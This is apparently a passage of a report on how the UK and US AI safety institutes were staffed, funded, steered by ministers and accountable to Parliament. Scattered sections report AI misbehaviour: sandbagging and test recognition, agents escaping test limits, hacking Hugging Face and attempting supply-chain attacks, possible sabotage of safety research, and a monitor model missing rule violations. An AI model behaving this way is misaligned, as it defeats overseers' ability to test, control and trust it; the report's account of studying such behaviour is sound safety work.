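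Even these salaries are low by the standards of AI companies. When the institute first advertised in 2023, The Stack compared its range of £85,000 to £135,000 with an average of about £39,000 for civil servants in London. It also cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million. That figure is old and probably described only the best-paid people, and the companies' own advertisements in 2023 did not disclose pay. But $1 million is still about five times the top of the institute's technical scale, which has risen by only £10,000 since 2023.

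The institute therefore has to compete in other ways, by offering researchers early access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines and a chance to influence the government.

The main US federal pay scale capped salaries at $191,900 in 2024, which was about £150,000 at the time and close to the top of the British technical scale. Some federal programmes can pay more, and Christiano's pay is not public. Money for hiring was also short. Axios (2024) reported in April that NIST was "short on cash" and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out its part of President Biden's executive order on AI.

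### When the scientist earns more than the director

In June 2026 the British institute advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000 and a director at £100,000 to £162,500, although it called the two posts equal. Even a director at the top of the range would earn at least £67,500 less than the chief research officer. A director at the bottom would earn less than a Level 5 researcher several ranks below.

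The scientist would also earn more than the official above them both, the director general for AI and emerging technology. DSIT had advertised that post earlier in the year at £174,000, according to Dunton, in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The closest comparison is with the officials who run whole ministries. *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025* (2026) lists the top official at the Ministry of Defence at £205,000 to £210,000 and their counterpart at the Foreign Office at £235,000 to £240,000.

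There are precedents for paying specialists this much. The same list includes a chief risk officer at UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, who is graded as a director and earns at least £225,000. The Treasury approved that salary, according to a note beside the entry. The chief research officer's pay presumably needed Treasury approval too.

Paying a technical chief more than the director makes sense if pay depends on scarcity rather than rank. Few people have led major AI research, and those who have can earn far more at a company, while the director's skills are more common in government. Career officials also get permanent jobs, which most of the researchers do not.

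Pay also affects authority. Staff who know that one of two nominally equal leaders earns at least 40% more may assume that this leader makes the final decisions. The scientist can also threaten to leave for a much larger salary, which gives a director who wants to keep the institute's best-known researcher a reason to give way. But officials prepare the pay cases and deal with the Treasury, so researchers depend on them for part of their income. This tension is only a reasonable inference from the figures. No public account describes a quarrel over pay between leaders of the British institute, and it is not clear that anyone ever took the £230,000 post.

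### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over it. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to resign.

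The complaint was partly about how Christiano was hired. One source said that the department had rushed him through the process and that nobody had known until that day. The choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo. The complaint was also about his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism say that its focus on a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present risks such as bias and misinformation.

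Christiano's forecasts added to the worry. He had put the chance that AI development ends in "doom" at 50%, according to an April 2024 Ars Technica report reposted on NewsBlur. Some critics regarded such predictions as speculation and did not want an agency devoted to precise measurement to encourage it.

NIST had already faced a related complaint in December 2023, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the agency about a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. They criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants, and described findings in AI safety research as "often self-referential", as VentureBeat reported in February 2024. So lawmakers, as well as a few anonymous employees, were worried about a small, like-minded community getting public positions without open competition.

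Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argued for Christiano's appointment. Biden's executive order required NIST to examine whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. The order also set tight deadlines, so he thought a quick hire was worth celebrating. But he sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to carefully measuring things that already existed and the new institute would have to test for hypothetical dangers. He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out some of the agency's best scientists.

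The Commerce Department never answered the objections in detail. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Elizabeth Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no reply when it published. Ars Technica later reported that the department does not comment on staffing. Raimondo went ahead with the appointments and called all five new appointees "the best in their fields" in a statement carried by MeriTalk. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "very pleased" to welcome them, as would be expected in a press release from her own department.

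It was unclear in April whether anyone had resigned, and no later report has linked a departure from NIST to the appointment. Some opposition inside the agency seems likely, because the complaint fits both NIST's habits and the earlier letter from Congress. The evidence for a mass walkout is much weaker. If Raimondo chose Christiano herself, as VentureBeat's sources said, the decision came from two levels above the institute's director, Kelly, whose part in it is unknown.

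### Conflict-of-interest rules

Hogarth is the only leader of either institute whose conflict-of-interest arrangements are public in any detail. He was an investor in AI companies when he became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023, and he agreed a set of restrictions with DSIT's permanent secretary. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists three main requirements:

- He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work.
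- He had to withdraw from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He could not share non-public information from the role with his outside interests.

Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT had judged to be outside the scope. The sale prices were fixed at their June 2023 level so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. Anthropic's value then rose steeply, so selling at the June price may have cost him a good deal of money. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

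He kept his job as a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a passive minority investor in a fund. These terms cover the obvious cases but are harder to apply to a start-up that the institute doesn't study but whose prospects depend on what the big AI companies do next. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether he follows the ban on sharing information.

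Much less is public about the rules for technical staff. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the British institute, which tests OpenAI's models. AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, so a former employee can keep a financial interest for years. There is no public record of whether Leung had any shares or stood aside from work on OpenAI. When the Cabinet Office announced her move to vice-chair in September 2026, it disclosed a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution but said nothing about earlier financial interests.

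In the United States, federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests. Under ethics rules, new employees should also stay out of most matters involving an organisation that employed them in the past year, unless the agency gives permission. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI some years before he joined the government, so the one-year rule was more likely to matter for the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded. A project he launched there to test companies' models became part of METR, an independent evaluation group. An official in that position could favour METR's methods without gaining financially. The Commerce Department has not published any recusal by Christiano.

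The fullest disclosure therefore concerns Hogarth, whose post had the least formal power. Leung and Christiano were much closer to the testing, but almost nothing is known about which holdings they had to sell or which matters they had to stay out of. They may have followed strict rules, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

### Whether industry experience helps or compromises

The main argument for hiring from AI companies is that their staff have practical knowledge. Someone who has trained a large model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be and which of a company's assurances to doubt. The institute's model transparency team, for example, reviews developers' own risk assessments before the developers decide whether to release a model. In its job advertisement, the team promises colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company may also be more willing to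 open its systems to testers it respects.

However, the same people may go easy on former colleagues, or share their former employers' assumptions about which risks matter, which selling their shares would not change. The objection to Christiano was mostly about such assumptions, since nobody in the reporting accused him of seeking money. No conflict-of-interest rule could have settled that objection, and the practical remedy is to hire people who disagree with one another.

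A researcher's next job may create a bigger conflict of interest than their last one. Somebody on a 24-month contract could be assessing a company's model while hoping to work there a few months later, at several times the salary. The institute's job advertisements do not mention any limit on where researchers can work afterwards. Secondments from AI companies carry a similar risk, because the researcher remains the company's employee. There is no public evidence that either institute has borrowed staff from a developer whose models it tests.

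Members of Parliament have objected to people holding public and company posts at the same time. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. In a letter, a House of Commons committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as chair on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

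## Who chose what to research

Researchers' assumptions about risk matter more if those researchers also decide what an institute studies. In Britain, politicians set the institute's mission, officials and scientists negotiate the list of risks, and scientists choose the methods and experiments.

No published rule sets out this division, which is inferred from the British institute's founding paper, research agenda and output. It held only partly in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, removed one subject from the list of risks and added another. Between March and June of that year, the United States government rewrote its institute's mission and the instructions to outside researchers.

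### From proposal to funded team

The British mission came from ministers. Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, presented the founding paper to Parliament in November 2023. In it, DSIT listed four subjects for the institute's early tests:

- abilities that malicious people could misuse, such as help with cyber attacks or weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, discrimination and biased answers
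- the strength of the safeguards around AI systems
- loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what a system does

DSIT expected the list to grow and let the institute adjust its activities within the mission.

By May 2025 the AI Security Institute had published its own list, *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science (AI that helps legitimate researchers but could also help someone make a weapon), autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence over people. Other teams work on remedies. The institute favoured risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. It also considered whether a government body was the best one to work on the solution, which is a reason to leave some interesting problems to universities.

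Ideas for new work come from the research teams, other parts of government and the national security agencies. The cyber team, for example, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, to determine which attacks to worry about.

Somebody then has to check proposals against ministers' wishes. Under each of the agenda's ten research headings, the institute wrote that it might add topics "informed by government priorities" after consulting experts. This wording gives ministers some influence but not a veto over each project. The institute has not published who checks the proposals, but it is most likely the director, who answers to officials and ministers.

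The research unit's deputy directors, who included Nate Burnikell until 2026, assigned the staff. The AI Security Institute has priority access to a national supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but it is unclear who divides the institute's share among the teams.

A minister can stop a project by removing the subject, the permanent secretary by refusing to fund it, and a deputy director by reassigning the researchers. A company can also end a study of its unreleased model by withdrawing access.

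Scientists have much more freedom once a subject is on the list. A minister could reasonably ask for research on models that deceive their testers, but would have little to add about which detection methods to try. One example is the scientists' work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. In the agenda, they planned tests for models that misbehave too rarely for a small number of trials to catch, models that wait until a date after the tests, and models that recognise they are being tested. They also planned to compare detection methods that use only a model's output with methods that examine its internal workings. In late 2025 they published the results of an exercise that tested ten such methods.

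### The change of remit in February 2025

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to Say, this followed controversy over signs that the government cared less about AI safety, and over Britain and the United States refusing to sign an international agreement on AI.

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. An open model is one whose developer lets others download and modify it.

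| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's changes, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks and weapons | included | emphasised | cyber misuse; dual-use science |
| Other crime | barely mentioned | new team | criminal misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | included | removed | not listed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | included | not mentioned | human influence |
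| Wider effects on society | included | not mentioned | societal resilience |
| Loss of control | included | kept | autonomous systems; control; alignment |

When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he said its work "won't change". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is true of weapons and cyber attacks but not of bias, which the founding paper had named among the subjects for early tests. DSIT had suggested in 2023 that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. Kyle said other DSIT programmes would deal with bias instead.

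It is hard to tell which research stopped. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts since early 2024, has no titles about bias from before the institute was renamed. However, the list does not include everything the teams did, and some early demonstrations may have covered bias. Kyle probably did more to rule out future work on bias than to end a large existing programme.

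Kyle's narrowing removed bias and free speech, the two subjects most likely to cause a political argument, but the institute's other research on society continued or grew. The institute described its work on societal resilience as new for 2025, and planned to study people's overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and markets made unstable by many AI systems interacting. It later published studies of how chatbots inform voters and how they persuade people.

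The new criminal misuse work fits the three-way division of choices well. Kyle chose the subject. The institute's researchers then worked with the Home Office, the police and the security agencies on plausible ways for criminals to use AI. They and their government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from a company's auditors, and reworded them many times. The researchers gave these to a range of models and had another AI model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. They acknowledged that this measured only whether a model complied with a single text request. To find out whether the help would be useful to a criminal, they planned to compare people using AI with people using only an internet search.

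The instruction to test all models is less clearly a case of ministerial control. DSIT had already included open systems in 2023, though in its first year the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available. After Kyle's letter, it published more on open models, including a 2026 study that found the leading ones were four to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks. That gap is small enough that the scientists might well have tested open models without being told to.

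In its announcement, the government quoted only one person from the institute, its chair Ian Hogarth, who agreed with Kyle that the institute had focused on security from the start. The institute's researchers are not known to have protested publicly, but this is weak evidence that they approved, because serving civil servants rarely criticise a minister openly.

The main public criticism came from outside the institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against the technology.

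### Alignment research under a security remit

Alignment research grew after February 2025, though it might have looked vulnerable because it deals with a danger that comes from the AI itself, without any criminal or hostile state behind it.

Geoffrey Irving, then the British institute's chief scientist, was its most prominent advocate inside government. He recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led an alignment team at DeepMind. In August 2024 the institute announced research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The research would focus on loss of control.

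The AI Security Institute has not published when it formed its alignment team. The team existed by 11 March 2025, when the institute advertised jobs on it in the post *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. That was less than four weeks after Kyle's speech, so planning for the team probably began before the speech. In the same post, the institute called loss of control a security risk and promised to expand its research on remedies.

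The scientists chose the method themselves. The team first focused on training AI systems to be honest, partly through debate, a technique that Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. In a debate, one AI system argues for an answer, another looks for flaws in the argument, and a human judges. This is meant to help a person check an answer that would be too difficult to check alone, by having a capable opponent point out its weak spots.

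In the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a more technical plan from May 2025, the researchers listed four claims that a developer would have to defend before trusting a system trained this way:

1. Training really taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the players play it well.
3. The system will behave the same way after release.
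4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each claim has gaps, and the team wanted to turn them into problems that mathematicians and computer scientists could work on separately. The best-known gap threatens the second claim. A dishonest debater can produce a long, tangled argument fairly quickly, but an honest opponent may need exponentially longer to find the flaw. As the argument grows, finding the flaw can soon take impossibly long, so the dishonest side could win.

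The fourth claim is difficult for another reason. The team was looking for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet a given standard if its training has enough time, data and computing power. Even a successful proof would usually allow a small error rate, ε. Standard theory treats these errors as random, but a deceptive and very capable model might be able to give its few wrong answers where they would do the most damage.

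Ministers probably had no opinion on these research choices. Leaving them to scientists risks letting a chief scientist favour a familiar approach. One reader who commented on the team's plan did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The team also said it would look beyond its first approach as it found promising alternatives.

In March 2025 the institute opened a Challenge Fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. DSIT (2025) promised to prioritise ideas that would not go ahead without its support. The much larger Alignment Project followed on 30 July. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's initial backing at over £15 million, from a coalition that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers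 could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon also offered computing credits.

Total funding reached £27 million in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team ability. It helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000. The projects ranged from the economics of incentives to a method for making the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

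Outside money let the institute support more research than its own budget allowed, but it also brought in funders with an interest in the results. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, contributed £5.6 million. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was on the project's advisory board at the time. The institute did not say in its announcement how it had handled that connection, or whether the board had any part in choosing the winners. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Bengio influenced the selection.

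Kyle and Irving gave different reasons for the project when they launched it. Kyle said that alignment was at the heart of the institute's work "safeguarding our national security", and that it would help bring growth and skilled jobs. Irving said that highly capable systems could act beyond human control, and did not mention national security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* accommodated both reasons, telling applicants that the project would fund ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" and ways to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

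The scientists' wording had a basis in government policy. In his letter to the science committee, Kyle had cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves". The founding paper had also included loss of control. But the meaning of "security" had changed. In 2023 DSIT had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, and had put harms caused by AI under "safety". Kyle used "security" for serious dangers to the public, which is broad enough to include an AI system that nobody can control. By February 2026 ministers were also presenting alignment as a way to build public trust in AI, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

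In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for another round of grants would open in the summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, it called a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, though it promised other academic grants. The institute has not explained who made the decision or why. Irving has since left, but nothing published links his departure to the change. The institute's home page still lists alignment as part of its research.

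### New priorities in 2026

Some of the institute's newest work followed an accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In September its researchers published simulations of how often GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, would attempt unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. In October they examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack in the original incident. The institute also tightened the security of its tests. The scientists appear to have chosen this research in response to the incident, without waiting for a new mission.

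On 12 October the institute published its view of the technical practices that leading AI developers most urgently need, and said it would develop them with the industry. These priorities are partly aimed at the companies.

Another priority went from researchers to the prime minister over three years. In the 2023 founding paper, DSIT said the institute might track whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI. The following year the institute paid Epoch AI, a research group, to ask AI researchers how far their own work could be automated. By April 2026 the institute was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research when asked to help with it.

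In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The next day, Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham responded with the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

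### The American changes of mission

Raimondo released the American institute's strategic vision in May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. It set three broad goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations working on them. These goals left the staff to make most of the detailed choices. The document was published in the institute's name. Judging by their titles, Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, probably had a large part in drafting it, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director, presumably approved it.

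President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That did not abolish the American institute, as Fortune noted the following month, but the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The possible loss of researchers put the institute's research agenda at risk even before anyone changed its mission.

In March 2025, according to Wired, NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the institute's consortium, the companies, universities and other groups that work with it. The revision dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. It asked partners to prioritise human flourishing, economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". The person who wrote the revision is not publicly known. Its language closely follows an executive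 order that Trump had signed in January, so the priorities almost certainly came from the White House even if a NIST official drafted the text.

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute in June, he announced its next mission in his own name. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI. It would also represent American interests against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. In its AI Action Plan in July, the White House asked the institute to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

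The work changed less than the new language suggests. Paul Christiano's job in 2024 was to test models for national security dangers, and his successors were still running such tests in 2026. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it behind the leading closed American models. The White House also remained open to alignment research, calling for funding similar to Britain's Alignment Project a week before that project launched, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

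American political leaders intervened in more detail than Kyle did. Kyle took bias off the British list and gave it to another part of his department. The American government replaced fairness with a different idea of bias and wrote the change into agreements with outside researchers.

### Should scientists or ministers decide?

The best argument for giving scientists more say is that they often notice a danger before it becomes a political issue. The British institute was studying AI that helps to build AI about two years before Burnham took up the subject. Few voters were asking for this research in 2024, and a minister guided by public concern would probably have spent the money on something else.

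But one good prediction does not prove that scientists generally choose well. Researchers worry about many things, and some of their worries will prove unfounded. They also tend to favour problems they already know how to work on. Ministers deserve some of the credit here too, since DSIT put loss of control into the founding paper and Kyle kept it there.

Elected governments also have a claim to choose what the institutes research, because taxpayers fund the work and deciding which harms deserve public money is partly a question of values. A scientist can estimate how much a chatbot helps a fraudster or how often it discriminates against job applicants, but has no special authority to say which harm should take priority. Voters can also remove ministers who choose badly, but they cannot remove a chief scientist.

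Birtwistle's criticism shows the weakness of relying on elections alone. The people most affected by biased AI may be too few or too powerless to influence the government, and a minister can drop their problem with little political risk. Publishing the research priorities helps outsiders see which subjects have been dropped. The British agenda lets them do this for most subjects, but it leaves out the details of dual-use science, which includes some of the institute's most sensitive work. For that work, outsiders have to trust the officials and scientists who can see the whole programme.

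Ministers have a stronger case for choosing the subject of research than for choosing its results. When Kyle told the British institute to study crime, its researchers remained free to report that AI gave criminals little help. The American instruction to reduce "ideological bias" assumed that the bias existed and needed correcting, which researchers would normally have to establish first.

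## Who dealt with ministers, the White House and Parliament

In Britain, an outside chair, a chief technology officer and, most recently, the British institute's two directors have had direct access to the prime minister. The American institute's first director came from the White House, but by mid-2026 her successors seem to have had little part in the government's biggest decisions about AI models.

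Official announcements and parliamentary papers show who reported to whom and who spoke in public. They rarely show how often people met or whose advice a minister took, so most claims about influence are inferences. There is even less evidence on the American side, and for 2026 it comes from press reports.

### The chair and the first director

Ian Hogarth was the first to have direct access to ministers. As chair, he reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary rather than to the civil servants who managed everyone else.

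The value of such a route depends on the prime minister's interest. Rishi Sunak was very interested. He announced the AI companies' promises of access himself, and in 2026 he was still telling reporters that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star). It is unclear how much his successors used their line to Hogarth.

Oliver Ilott, the first director, had no formal direct line to the prime minister, but he had recently been the prime minister's deputy principal private secretary. A private office manages the papers and meetings that reach its minister, so Ilott would have known the process and many of the people who ran it. No public account describes him using those contacts for the institute, but given his career, he could probably get Downing Street's attention, as Hogarth could.

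### The departmental route

Most business presumably went through the sponsoring department, whose senior officials could comment on the institute's advice before a minister saw it. Ministers decided what to say in public.

After renaming the institute in February 2025, Kyle promised to update both Houses of Parliament on its work himself. A year later, Narayan, a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether DSIT's modelling of the risks from frontier AI was adequate by describing the institute's work with companies and the national security agencies (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the official record (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

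Committee chairs also send their questions to the minister. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, which is a question for a minister. She also asked how confident the government was in the developers' own pre-release tests. The institute's researchers are better placed than any minister to judge those tests. They presumably help draft such answers, which go out under the minister's name.

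The route became shorter in July 2026, when the government moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham also gave Narayan, by then the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

On 15 August 2025 the UK government made Leung the prime minister's AI adviser while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. It said she would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between Number 10 and the institute. She held both jobs until the end of September 2026. The prime minister changed during that period, when Burnham took over in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

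For more than 13 months, the institute's leading technologist had a more direct formal line to the prime minister than its director did. Neither the government nor the people involved have described how this affected the director, so the effects have to be inferred from the reporting lines.

The director probably lost some control over what the prime minister heard about the institute. If the director thought a test result was too uncertain to act on and Leung disagreed, the director's view would go up through the director general, while Leung could raise hers the next time she saw the prime minister. A director who knew this would have good reason to settle the matter with Leung before writing to anyone. Leung's second job therefore probably strengthened her position inside the institute as well as outside it.

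The timing also helped Leung. She became an adviser at the start of the roughly two-month gap between Ilott's and Adam Beaumont's terms as director. During that gap she was probably the institute's most prominent full-time leader, though Ilott still oversaw it as interim director general. When Beaumont arrived as interim director, she had already been there for two years.

But a director could also benefit from having a colleague in Number 10. If a company refused access to a model, or the Treasury resisted a pay request, Leung could explain the problem to the prime minister's staff. The AI Security Institute publicised the connection on its website, which listed Beaumont first, as his rank required, and described Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser.

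As adviser, Leung also worked on matters well beyond the institute. When she gave up both posts, the Cabinet Office quoted Narayan crediting her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for new data centres. Her work on data centres would have left her less time to manage research, so Beaumont and the deputy directors may have gained day-to-day control of the institute while Leung gained influence over policy.

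The double post also created a possible conflict of interest. A prime minister deciding on the institute's budget or legal powers would naturally ask the AI adviser, but Leung also helped to run the institute. As adviser, she was supposed to help unlock the economic benefits of AI, while her institute looked for its dangers. One person can do both jobs honestly, but the prime minister was less likely to hear about the benefits and the dangers from different people. The government has published no rules for handling this, and there is no public evidence that it caused a dispute.

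### Complaints in the House of Commons

The institute's relations with Parliament were poor in late summer 2026. In July the Business and Trade Committee had asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to the new director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

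Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan. A minister, not de Zoete, is ultimately accountable for the institute.

The delay may have had an innocent explanation. Burnham took office and broke up DSIT in July, and the institute changed directors in August, so a request for a meeting could easily have been forgotten. The committee had also asked rather late, apparently around the time of its 8 July hearing or soon afterwards. At that hearing, Byrne introduced Narayan and two other ministers as the inquiry's final panel (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

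De Zoete does not appear to have published a reply. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September, but he was answering a different letter about AI regulation, dated 16 September. He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before and said he looked forward to meeting in October.

The institute did give evidence on 13 October, five weeks after the complaint. By then the committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and was opening a new inquiry, described in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, followed by representatives of four AI companies. The institute appeared on the last panel, with senior government officials. MPs could question it in public about AI safety, although their July request had concerned AI and jobs.

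According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked at Prime Minister's Questions in early autumn about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep people safer. In the quoted part of his answer, he neither confirmed nor denied the report.

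The Cabinet Office's statement was no clearer. A spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but the example given was a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In June, ministers cited early access to Anthropic's models as evidence of Britain's standing. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute's whole way of working, which relies on such access, had been under threat.

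It is awkward for the institute's own leaders to publicly discuss losing access to a model, because a scientist or director who criticises a developer may find it harder to get the next model. Ministers have less to lose and can threaten to change the law, so the department was probably the right body to answer Davey's question, but it did not answer it.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team was aware of AI but did not treat it as a priority in itself. In September Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. By the end of November he was warning MPs about machines that might build their own successors.

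On Saturday 28 November, the weekend before the warning, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The institute's four-page letter reached him on Sunday. On Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, and his office published the letter that afternoon at his request.

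#### Who signed it

De Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the letter. Neither came to the institute as a scientist, and none of the published accounts mentions a scientist signing. This may be partly because there was no technical chief senior enough to sign, as Leung was no longer chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving was no longer chief scientist.

Sources differ on Burnikell's title. He became chief strategy officer in August, but *Burnham* (Self, 2026), an article that quotes the letter at length, calls him "director of research". Self probably took that title from the letter. It would also fit the institute's web page, which calls de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors". Most likely Burnikell had become director of research by late November, though neither the institute nor the Cabinet Office seems to have announced a change.

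If so, a career official now has a title very close to the one Irving, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield held as research directors. They were established researchers, whereas Burnikell's experience is in managing research teams. This would also bring the institute closer to the shared leadership it advertised in June.

#### What it said and how certain it was

The letter depended heavily on technical work that the two signatories could not have done alone. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, has the fullest list of the letter's figures. It gets the publication date wrong by a day but otherwise agrees with the other accounts.

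OpenAI reported that its average researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day the researcher works, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February.

Other figures came from the institute's own tests of whether people can still check what AI systems do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When the testers used it to monitor another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. That rose to 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, although one would expect the extra information to help.

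The institute had also measured how quickly AI was improving at hacking. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

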